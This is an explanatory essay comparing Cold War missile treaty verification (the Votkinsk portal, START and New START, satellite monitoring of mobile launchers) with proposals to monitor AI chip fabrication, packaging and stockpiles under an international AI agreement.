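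The checks resumed within four days after the owner announced that the dispersal was over. The owner had to supply the information it had withheld, and the other side could request two extra displays within 30 days to help it look for launchers added to the force during the dispersal.

### Launchers at unknown sites

Displays worked best against a country that cheated by keeping extra launchers at its declared bases. Each request could force it to move them, and each move gave satellites another chance to see them. But opening a garage would not have revealed spare missiles stored elsewhere, which came under separate limits. Satellite photographs of a data centre have a similar weakness, because they show the building but not the chips inside.

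The United States also had to choose display sites from the restricted areas that the Soviet Union had declared, so a display would never have included a launcher in a shed far from any base. A photograph of the launcher there could have proved a violation, but the United States would have had to find the shed by other means.

Gates's analysts had doubted they could confidently call a hidden force of launchers illegal. START's boundaries made that judgment much easier for launchers outside the deployment areas. Inside those areas, a launcher in the forest could be on a routine training trip, so to establish a violation, analysts would still have had to count more launchers than the base was allowed.

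## Monitoring without a factory gate

American inspectors left the Votkinsk missile plant in December 2009. Four months later, Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, which limited Russia's deployed missiles, including mobile ones, but did not provide for inspectors to return to the plant. The treaty is therefore a test of whether the United States had needed inspectors there, but only a partial one, because they had already counted missiles leaving the plant for 15 years under START, and the United States kept the records.

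### Why the inspectors left

By the time the American monitoring site closed, it had become obscure even to specialists. In *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility*, a November 2009 post on an arms control blog, Lewis wrote that colleagues were debating whether any Americans were still there. The latest news Lewis could find was about a consul general's visit in 2006.

Russia wanted the post closed most likely because the arrangement had become one-sided. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia had withdrawn its inspectors from Utah years earlier, when the United States stopped making motors for the MX, so only Russia still had foreign inspectors at a missile plant. Votkinsk was also making newer missiles by then, the SS-27 and the RS-24.

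Russia made this kind of complaint openly about telemetry, the data a missile broadcasts during a flight test, which START required both sides to share. Russia called this unfair because it was developing new missiles, while the United States only occasionally tested old ones. The two sides compromised by agreeing to exchange telemetry from up to five launches a year, but they did not keep inspectors at the factory gate, even part of the time.

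New START entered into force in February 2011, which left 14 months without inspections. Russia was adding six or seven missiles a year, so perhaps seven or eight joined its force in that time without an American seeing them leave the plant.

### Notices in place of inspectors

New START required Russia to announce each new missile at least 48 hours before it left the plant. This gave the United States time to plan satellite photographs, but a photograph of an announced departure only confirms what Russia has already said. To catch an unannounced departure, a satellite would have to pass over at the right moment, and an analyst would have to recognise the vehicle.

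Suppose satellites detected one missile departure in five. A single unannounced missile would have an 80 percent chance of escaping notice, but the chance that ten would all escape is only about 11 percent. Satellites might therefore be a fair substitute for inspectors in detecting a large scheme, but not a small one.

New START extended unique identifiers to all the missiles and heavy bombers it limited. Russia had to update a shared database when an item moved, and American inspectors could check the numbers at a site against the database. However, no American was at the plant to record a new missile's number before it left.

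New START allowed 18 inspections a year, according to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a proposal for monitoring nuclear forces by satellite. START had allowed 28 a year in its main categories: 15 to check data or suspect sites, 10 to count reentry vehicles and 3 at former sites.

Mobile launchers could also avoid an inspection. After the Americans announced which base they wanted to visit, Russia had an hour to stop traffic in and out. Morić and Korda, citing a book by the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, write that this was often long enough for launchers to drive away. Launchers were allowed to patrol, so their absence didn't prove a violation, but it left inspectors with fewer to check.

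| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| New mobile missiles | Inspectors counted them at the gate | Owner gave 48 hours' notice |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile missiles | All limited missiles and heavy bombers |
| Spare mobile missiles | At most 250 | No limit |
| Spare mobile launchers | At most 110 | No separate limit, but part of an overall limit of 800 launchers and bombers |
| Large exercises | Notices, with a right to inspect afterwards | Neither |
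| Displays of road-mobile launchers | On request | None |
| Main yearly inspections | 28 | 18 |

The loss of displays and of inspections after exercises made it harder to count launchers, because only the routine inspections remained.

### Could Russia have built a secret reserve?

Ford's objection to legal reloads did not depend on whether inspectors monitored the factory gate. Inspectors there could have counted the spare missiles, but could not have called them a violation because they were legal.

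Other critics worried that Russia might not declare all its missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service. They argued that nobody was independently counting new missiles, and that because Russia supplied the serial numbers, the United States could not be sure each number was unique. Without notices or inspections around exercises, they added, Russia might also bring extra missiles into a deployment area along with launchers returning from the field.

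American negotiators replied that they could still follow each missile from "cradle to grave". Ellen Tauscher, a senior State Department official, acknowledged that the United States would have less oversight of Votkinsk than under START, but said the other measures would provide "everything that we need". Missiles hidden before START would be old and probably badly maintained. Russia was also expected to cut its forces with or without a treaty, as its older missiles reached the end of their service lives.

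The defenders' best argument was that Russia was building so few missiles. Suppose Votkinsk declared seven missiles a year and secretly shipped one more. After 15 years, Russia would have 15 hidden missiles, which would matter little compared with a declared force of several hundred. To hide about 100, it would have had to double the plant's output and bring in twice as many motors for all 15 years, which would have been much harder to conceal.

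This argument works less well for a busy factory. If the plant had declared 80 missiles a year, the same proportion of secret ones would have come to about 170 over 15 years. The United States could do without the inspectors more safely in 2010 than in 1988, partly because Russia was building slowly and partly because the inspectors had already done much of their work.

Ford was right about the reloads, but the worry about missiles on trains mattered less. Russia had already eliminated its rail-mobile SS-24s under START, and New START's general definition of a missile launcher was broad enough to cover a new rail-mobile launcher.

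### What American officials concluded

The State Department's 2020 compliance report found both countries in full compliance with New START, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. This counts in the treaty's favour, but it cannot rule out a small hidden reserve, because officials relied on the same monitoring that the critics considered too weak.

The treaty's monitoring then collapsed for political reasons. The Arms Control Association reports that in January 2023 the State Department told Congress it could not certify Russian compliance because Russia was refusing inspections. On 28 February Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data and notices. Moscow said it would resume only if Washington ended its support for Ukraine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States then withheld its own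 data and notices, though the two countries still warned each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

For the treaty's last three years, the United States therefore had neither inspectors at the gate nor the measures that had replaced them. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department judged with "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but added that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for part of the year. In March 2022 Russia had declared 1,474, only 76 below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

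Inspectors at Votkinsk could not have settled this doubt, because it concerned how many warheads Russia had put on missiles at its bases and in its submarines. The U.S. State Department instead wanted to restore twice-yearly declarations, notices when missiles moved in or out of storage, and inspections at which Americans chose a missile and counted its reentry vehicles. Even these would have left some uncertainty about the exact number of warheads.

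Morić and Korda take the department's finding as evidence that satellites and other remote sensors could detect significant violations for at least two years after the last inspection. This is a reasonable inference about American confidence, but the finding is a weak test of the sensors themselves. If Russia did not attempt a large violation, the sensors were never tested on one. American analysts could also still use what they had learned from years of inspections and declarations, which becomes less useful as Russia replaces its missiles.

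### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing replaced it. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said the idea sounded good, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally answered. Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". American officials want the next agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, and to deal with China's growing arsenal. China said in February that it would not join disarmament negotiations at that stage.

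On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but neither side has to prove that it is doing so.

Russia could expand its force quickly without hidden missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its existing ICBMs, because several types carry fewer than they can hold. The United States could add a similar number to its own ICBMs, though this would take a lot of time and labour. A new treaty would therefore need ways to check how many warheads known missiles carry, as well as ways to find hidden missiles.

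US-Russian arms control talks had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate. It is too early to say whether China has dropped the demand.

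Morić and Korda suggested a way to check limits without inspectors, because Russia opposes admitting them. They call it "cooperative technical means", because each side would help the other's satellites see its forces. The two countries would resume exchanging data and announcing new missiles. Mobile launchers at their bases would carry a code that satellites could read, and crews would display them either all the time or when a satellite was due. If a code would not fit or would reveal too much, the launchers could carry a simple mark for their base, which would let analysts count them without identifying each one. Crews could cover or remove the marks before going on patrol.

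The plan would bring back START's displays and make identifiers readable from space. But a painted code is at least as easy to copy as a serial number, and no inspector would be there to examine it. Morić and Korda accept that the plan would not give full confidence in the total number of launchers, but they think it would make large-scale cheating harder and more expensive.

### Looking for launchers from orbit

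Sharper photographs are not the main change since the 1980s. Commercial satellites now show details about 30 centimetres across, roughly what the Soviet general claimed for satellite images in 1989. The American company Vantor plans satellites that will show details of 20 centimetres, in a constellation due for completion after 2029, according to Washington Technology's *‘Hybrid constellations’ are making it hard for militaries to hide* (2026). American spy satellites are sharper still. After Trump published a classified photograph of an Iranian launch site in 2019, outside analysts concluded from it that these satellites could show details of 10 centimetres or less.

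The bigger changes are that there are many more satellites and private companies sell the images. Researchers can now do some of the work that once belonged to intelligence agencies. Morić and Korda show mobile launchers at a base in Pakistan, and analysts can classify these launchers by their size and the number and spacing of their axles. A government could also publish commercial images of a suspected violation without revealing what its own satellites can do.

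Radar satellites work at night and through cloud because they send out microwave pulses and measure the echoes. By comparing echoes from two passes, analysts can also find places where something disturbed the ground between passes. This method revealed the tracks of military vehicles in fields near Yelnya, in western Russia, before the invasion of Ukraine. It could reveal that a heavy vehicle had left a garage even if no satellite had imaged it leaving. Several countries besides the United States are now buying such satellites. Germany signed a contract worth €1.7 billion in December 2025, according to The Space Review.

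Software can greatly reduce the area people have to search. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) describes an earlier experiment that searched about 90,000 square kilometres of China's southeastern coast for air-defence missile sites. The software narrowed this to about 135 square kilometres, a 660-fold reduction. People checked the roughly 2,100 candidate locations in an average of 42 minutes, 81 times faster than they could search without the software.

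A deployment area under START could cover 125,000 square kilometres, and the same reduction would leave about 190 square kilometres. But an air-defence site stays in place and has launch pads in a recognisable layout, which a missile launcher under trees lacks. At 30 kilometres an hour, the launcher could also drive 21 kilometres in those 42 minutes. It would have even longer to move, because the satellite must first take the pictures and send them down.

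Software trained on radar images can learn to recognise the ground under a vehicle instead of the vehicle itself, and then fail when the same vehicle appears elsewhere. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) examines this problem in two collections of radar images, along with the effects of unfamiliar viewing angles and incomplete libraries of known vehicles. All three problems would matter in recognising a launcher that has left its base for the forest, particularly if it is a new type.

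False alarms would be a problem even for good software, because launchers are rare. Suppose an area contains 30 launchers and 50,000 other large vehicles. A program that recognises 90 percent of the launchers and mistakes one in a thousand of the other vehicles for a launcher would produce 27 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If the owner added 30 decoys that the program flagged as often as real launchers, it would produce 27 more false alarms, and only about a quarter of all the alarms would be correct.

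Decoys protect a missile force because an attacker may waste a warhead on each one. They are less useful to a government secretly exceeding a treaty limit, because they make its force look larger. But if analysts photographed a thirty-first launcher at a base allowed 30, the government could say that it was a dummy, like the training models under START. A treaty that allowed decoys would need a way to check such claims.

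Following a launcher after it leaves its garage is harder than photographing it there. As of August 2025, American forces still got most of their radar images of moving ground targets from aircraft, which cannot patrol over Russia in peacetime. The US Space Force had launched satellites that could help and planned to launch dedicated ones in 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force launching sats to ‘enable’ GMTI ahead of mission-dedicated birds* (2025). Morić and Korda wrote in late 2025 that satellites could not yet watch a place continuously in real time, so they were unlikely to regularly detect convoys carrying nuclear weapons.

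The 1980s fear of hidden mobile missiles has therefore weakened more for launchers than for stored missiles. It would now be much riskier for a government to run a secret force that regularly left its garages to train. But a missile in an ordinary warehouse is still out of sight, and faster searches help little until someone moves it or the site starts to look unusual.

Better tracking also has a drawback. In Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, Morić warns that if the United States always knew where China's mobile launchers were, China might doubt that it could retaliate after an attack. That fear would give a government good reason to refuse displays, build decoys and keep its launchers under cover, which would make them harder to count and to hit.

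## Chip fabrication as a checkpoint for AI

Votkinsk was worth watching because new SS-25s had to come out of its gate and inspectors could recognise them when they did. Some researchers hope that monitors at chip plants could do the same for AI. Their argument depends on five claims:

- Developers of advanced AI need large numbers of specialised chips.
- Only a few plants can make those chips.
- Nobody could build a second supply secretly or quickly.
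- Monitors could recognise an AI chip at the exit without learning its maker's secrets.
- The governments and companies that control the plants would let monitors in.

The claim about a second supply was the weakest one for missiles, because a secret assembly plant might have passed for a car factory. That claim is stronger for chips, but several of the others are weaker.

### The MIRI draft agreement

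In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty that includes monitoring of chip plants. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards AI far more capable than people as a threat to human survival.

Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any new AI model that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which the American company began shipping in 2022, would need about two years to reach that limit, and about 400 could reach it in a month.

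Under Article VI of the draft, an international technical body would monitor the plants that make AI chips and their main parts, and would track each new chip until it reached a declared data centre. Any plant where this could not be done would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but transfers of chip-making equipment would need the consent of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because chips go out of date within a few years, while a country that imported a production line and then left the agreement could go on making new chips for much longer.

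The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. Like START's limit on spare mobile missiles, the cap is meant to prevent a sudden expansion from a stockpile.

Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty's factory inspections as a precedent, but they leave the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. The United States and the Soviet Union took two years after signing the INF Treaty to settle such details for one plant in each country.

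Other proposals are also vague about chip plants. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, including MIRI's. Six would track chip production, but only three include inspections of the plants.

### Fewer chips for the same AI

The largest AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. That requirement is much less stable than any that missile inspectors faced. An SS-25 needed one first-stage motor in 1985 and still needed one 20 years later, whereas Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. At that rate, a task that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five, even if chips did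 not improve.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that American chips are not a permanent chokepoint for AI. Its reasons are that smugglers get around export controls, developers are learning to do more with the chips they have, and countries now compete over how widely they use AI as well as over who has the best model.

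The comment is about export controls, and only the point about efficiency is a strong argument against monitors at a plant. Smuggling mostly happens after chips have left the plant, and monitors could count chips correctly however widely people used AI. But if developers keep needing fewer chips, even a perfect count will eventually be of little use in judging who can build dangerous AI.

Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model for far less money than its American rivals had spent. But DeepSeek still needed a lot of hardware. Training its R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit in the MIRI draft, and would have taken 16 H100s about eight years. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's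 engineers and went back to Nvidia's chips.

Advanced AI still needs many chips, but this is probably becoming less true every year. Scher and colleagues want to slow this trend by restricting research into better algorithms, which they admit is controversial. Such a restriction would also be much harder to verify than the INF Treaty's ban on missile tests, because a new algorithm may leave no trace outside the office where somebody thought of it. They would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

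Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring production would hold up better than other checks as the number of chips needed fell, because monitors would track each chip. The search for hidden data centres would fail first, since small ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

Chatham House wants to keep export controls while adding limits on large training runs and checks on who uses advanced AI through cloud services. The MIRI draft also combines several kinds of control, so the two disagree less about chips than Chatham House's criticism of chokepoints might suggest.

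### Four places to put the gate

An AI chip consists of several pieces of silicon in one package. Logic dies do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply data fast enough to keep them busy. Monitors could count the machines that make the dies, the dies themselves, the memory, or the finished packages.

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. ASML's plant is the most like Votkinsk of any in the chip industry, because its products are large (an EUV machine can weigh 165 tons) and hard to mistake for anything else. But counting the machines does not show whether their owners use them to make AI chips or phone chips. A country can also make AI chips without EUV machines. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes dies for Huawei's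 AI chips on older machines by printing the same layer in several passes, though this is slower and the circuits are less dense.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic wafers, and nearly every leading AI chip depends on it. However, Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 12 percent of advanced logic production in 2025. Much of the rest went into products such as phones, so monitors at the exit of a TSMC plant would have to pick out the AI wafers, roughly one in eight.

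SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most HBM. The same four designers took more than 90 percent of it by value, so nearly every shipment would be relevant. But a designer can avoid HBM. Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses slower, more widely available memory, and Epoch expects the 950PR to make up half of Huawei's AI chips in 2026.

In packaging, a plant joins the dies and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI explains that ordinary packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. TSMC dominates the method that leading AI chips use, and the four designers took more than 90 percent of the capacity for this method too. TSMC could package about 600,000 wafers this way for chips shipped in 2025, while the world's supply of advanced logic wafers was more than three million.

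| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Share taken by the four designers in 2025 | Main way around a gate there |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Not specific to AI | Use older machines |
| Logic dies | TSMC | About 12 percent | Pass AI dies off as other products |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90 percent | Use slower memory |
| Packaging | TSMC | Over 90 percent | Package the parts elsewhere |

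The packaging plant is the best single checkpoint. As at Votkinsk, the parts are assembled there into the item that a treaty would count, and few other products leave through the same exit.

It also has a weakness that START never fixed, because parts can be sent elsewhere for assembly. When analysts took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, so monitors who watched only TSMC's packaging lines would have missed the finished chips. To catch such diversion, monitors would also have to count the dies and memory stacks and check that the totals matched the number of packages. American negotiators had wanted to account for every rocket motor in a similar way, but dropped the demand.

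Matching the totals would take some care because plants make logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them about 8 weeks before. At Nvidia's 2026 rate of production, the dies for about 900,000 chips would be between the two steps at any time, and monitors would have to check that they were there.

### Sixteen thousand chips a day

The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20 missiles under the INF Treaty. It had built them over roughly a decade, or about 65 a year, not counting any it fired in tests. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, or about 670 an hour, so monitors at the plants that supply Nvidia would see more chips in an hour than all the SS-20s destroyed under the treaty. They would also have to count Google's chips, about 800,000 of which shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

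| | SS-20 missiles | Nvidia's AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per year | About 65 | 5.9 million |
| Output per day | One every five or six days | About 16,000 |
| Missed if monitors overlook one in 1,000 | One in about 15 years | 5,900 a year |

Manufacturers already test and pack these chips, so the large numbers are manageable, but the accuracy required of the count is a problem. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could carry out as many operations per second. Nvidia's 2026 output is 23 million by this measure, so the 5,900 missing chips would be as powerful as about 23,000 H100s. That is more than 50 times what a developer would need to break the MIRI limit within a month. The limit is deliberately strict, but even 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a very large project, would be only about a day and a half of Nvidia's output.

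Small losses of working chips would be hard to notice because chip plants expect some dies and packages to fail, whereas a missile plant does not throw away a fixed share of its missiles. Suppose a packaging plant handles 6 million chips a year and reports that 5 percent are faulty. If the true figure is 4 percent, 60,000 working chips a year are being passed off as scrap. Monitors would therefore need to check the scrap as closely as they check what leaves through the plant's exit.

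Outside estimates could not replace a count at the plant. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from company accounts, prices and press reports, and the upper end of a typical 90 percent confidence interval is about twice the lower end. American estimates of Soviet SS-20s in 1988 varied more widely, but a gap of 60,000 chips would be too small to detect with either degree of uncertainty.

A cap would also need a unit of measurement. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output in 2028 would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's measured in operations per second, but about 3 percent measured by how fast the chips can read their memory, which matters more for some uses. START's negotiators faced a similar choice over how to count bombers.

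The industry's rapid growth helps monitors in one respect, because chips sold before monitoring began make up a shrinking share of the total. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each year's sales will exceed everything sold before. Monitors who started today would have counted about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold after one year, and about 84 percent after two. The American monitors at Votkinsk lacked this advantage, because every known SS-20 had left the plant before they arrived.

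But the uncounted chips would still exist, and Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on their number, not their share of the total. At this rate of growth, every nine months of delay would roughly double the computing power of the uncounted chips.

### China's own plants

A secret plant for leading AI chips would be much harder to build than a secret missile assembly plant. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today because of the size and complexity of the work, and expect it to remain so for the next few years. The builder would also need equipment that very few suppliers sell, and monitors could check those sales. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also proposes watching for the construction of new plants. As algorithms improve, a cheater might manage with weaker chips, and a plant for those would be easier to hide. Even so, Koopmanschap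 and Barten think such a plant would be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

The more pressing problem is that China is openly building a second supply of AI chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so together they will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

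Although that share is small for judging who leads in AI, it is large enough that a treaty could not leave Huawei out. Reaching the MIRI limit takes only about 400 H100s running for a month, and Huawei's output for 2026 is more than 2,000 times that number. Monitors would therefore have to cover Chinese plants from the start. START offers a precedent, since Americans monitored the missile plant at Pavlograd as well as the one at Votkinsk.

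China's main shortage in making AI chips is memory, and its logic plants are probably not the constraint. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC could produce tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei's AI chips if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, mostly foreign, and the other 750,000 are 950PRs.

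Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, but China's memory makers are expanding quickly. On optimistic assumptions, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch stresses that this would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's likely output in 2028. It would also be more than half of Nvidia's current output.

Monitoring chip plants could therefore still work despite a Chinese supply chain, provided that China joins the agreement, but it would have to cover more than a few plants in Taiwan and South Korea. Scher and colleagues mention China's emerging supply chain as a caveat and still consider monitoring "quite feasible", but their case is strongest if the agreement comes before Chinese production grows much further.

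### Recognising a chip without learning its secrets

Some features of a chip can help inspectors identify it without revealing sensitive details, as the length of a rocket stage did at Votkinsk. Scher and colleagues note that current AI chips differ from other chips in having large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that AI models consist of. A monitor would have to study the chip's design to find these circuits, but could find the memory without doing so. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, has eight stacks of HBM beside two large logic dies. A coarse X-ray might show that layout, which is public knowledge, without revealing how the circuits work.

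This test would miss Huawei's 950PR, which appears to have no HBM. The parties would have to define an AI chip by several features and keep revising the definition as designs changed. Missile inspectors had an easier task because the SS-20 was a finished design, while chip companies bring out new designs every year or two and can test them indoors.

Chips are also harder to check at the factory gate because they are small. Inspectors at Votkinsk could let through vehicles too short to hold a missile, but even the largest logic dies measure only about three centimetres on each side, so a thief could carry some out in a bag.

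Monitors would therefore probably have to work inside the plant. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches how they might do this, without recommending it as policy. Instruments on the chip-making machines would record their output, and monitors would compare this with the plant's purchases of materials. They would also check the building against its plans to find hidden rooms, look for undeclared machines, and watch the exits. Governments would search for undeclared plants using satellites, equipment suppliers' sales records, and inspections of suspicious sites.

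Baker's plan would detect small losses better than the Votkinsk gate did, because a cheater would have to falsify several records at once. It would also be far more intrusive. Soviet officials had worried about secrets even at Votkinsk, where the Americans stayed outside the assembly halls. Baker was unsure whether monitors could protect trade secrets as well for AI as they had in nuclear arms control.

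Baker was cautiously optimistic, arguing that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI through its hardware would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Chip production is more concentrated than uranium mining and processing, but uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and chips leave no similar trace.

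Baker also found that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems, including those of the INF Treaty and START, had no known major failures. This slightly overstates the INF Treaty's record, since its monitoring did not find the SS-23s in Eastern Europe. Baker notes that the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty about five years after Russia began developing the banned cruise missile. That was probably soon enough for a missile that Russia deployed slowly, but at the current rate of growth, yearly sales of AI computing power would increase almost a hundredfold in five years.

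Even a perfect checkpoint at a chip factory could not show what a chip would be used for. An SS-25 missile had one purpose, but hospitals, banks and software companies can use the same AI chips that a developer needs for a banned training run. Scher and colleagues reply that monitoring production would do little harm to the rest of the chip industry, because AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips. That resolves the problem for phones but not for the many civilian users of AI, which is why the draft also requires monitoring in data centres.

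### Who would let the monitors in

The United States and the Soviet Union could trade access to a missile plant in Utah for access to one in Votkinsk because each controlled its own plant. The most important chip plants are in Taiwan, which neither the United States nor China controls, and the main suppliers of memory and EUV machines are in South Korea and the Netherlands. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself give inspectors access to plants in any of these places.

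Taiwan is a particularly hard case because China claims it as its territory. The Taiwanese government would be reluctant to admit monitors who answered to a council on which Beijing had a veto, and Beijing would be reluctant to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Both governments might more readily accept international inspectors, as do the many countries that let the International Atomic Energy Agency into their nuclear plants. A plant in a third country does have an advantage, since neither Washington nor Beijing could simply order it to make extra chips in secret. This advantage will shrink as TSMC builds more plants in Arizona.

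China might join to secure its chip supply. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including the chips it makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. The MIRI draft would let members buy AI chips freely as long as monitors could track them, which would benefit China. But China's exposure also gives it a reason to keep building its own plants in case the agreement collapses.

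American export controls make this harder. Inspectors at Votkinsk counted missiles but had no say in who received them. The United States, by contrast, already uses its influence over chip plants to deny chips to China, and it keeps changing the rules. According to Chatham House, the Trump administration scrapped one set of controls in May 2025 and later allowed sales of some advanced chips with a 25 percent tariff, while Congress pushed for tighter limits. Chinese officials would have good reason to ask whether monitors at the factory gate were there to count chips or to help Washington withhold them.

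The companies would object to delays. The eight-day dispute over the X-ray machine cost the Votkinsk plant $27,000 in fines. Nvidia produces about 130,000 chips in eight days. At roughly $40,000 each, Epoch's price for one of Nvidia's leading models, those chips are worth more than $5 billion. Governments would probably insist on a time limit for faulty equipment, as at Votkinsk.

If monitoring proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would fall back on a ban on making new AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on this as a last resort and say it is feasible because few plants are involved, though they did not assess the political or commercial obstacles. A stopped plant is easier to check than a working one, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests checking with satellite images and measurements of electricity use. Closing the advanced logic plants would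 also stop the production of phone chips and much else, since AI chips made up only about an eighth of their output in 2025. Closing the packaging lines instead would mostly affect AI.

A ban on making AI chips would leave the chips already in use legal, so a single sighting would be less decisive than it was under the INF Treaty. Anyone who found an AI chip in a warehouse would have to show that it was made after the ban began.

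## Counting AI chips after they leave the factory

If monitors were posted at every chip plant tomorrow, they would miss all the chips already sold. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s was running by then, because buyers need time to install new chips.

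The stock is much larger now. It roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million chips were added that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the trend Epoch AI reports, they added about 33 million more and brought the total to a little over 50 million. This is a rough extrapolation, but Nvidia's expected 2026 output alone would bring the total to 43 million.

A declaration that omitted 1 percent of this stock would leave out half a million H100-equivalents. But analysts have better records than they had for the SS-20, because chip companies publish their revenue and customs offices record shipments. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million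 unaccounted for. Meta's main AI lab was using roughly that many at the end of 2025, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### Chips that went missing

American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China, but smugglers have taken some there anyway. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

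Huang did not say how many chips were involved. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers that number the most important thing the hearings could have established.

Outsiders have found only partial evidence of chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $34,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would cover roughly 95,000 chips. But customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, and they do not show which chips were in the servers.

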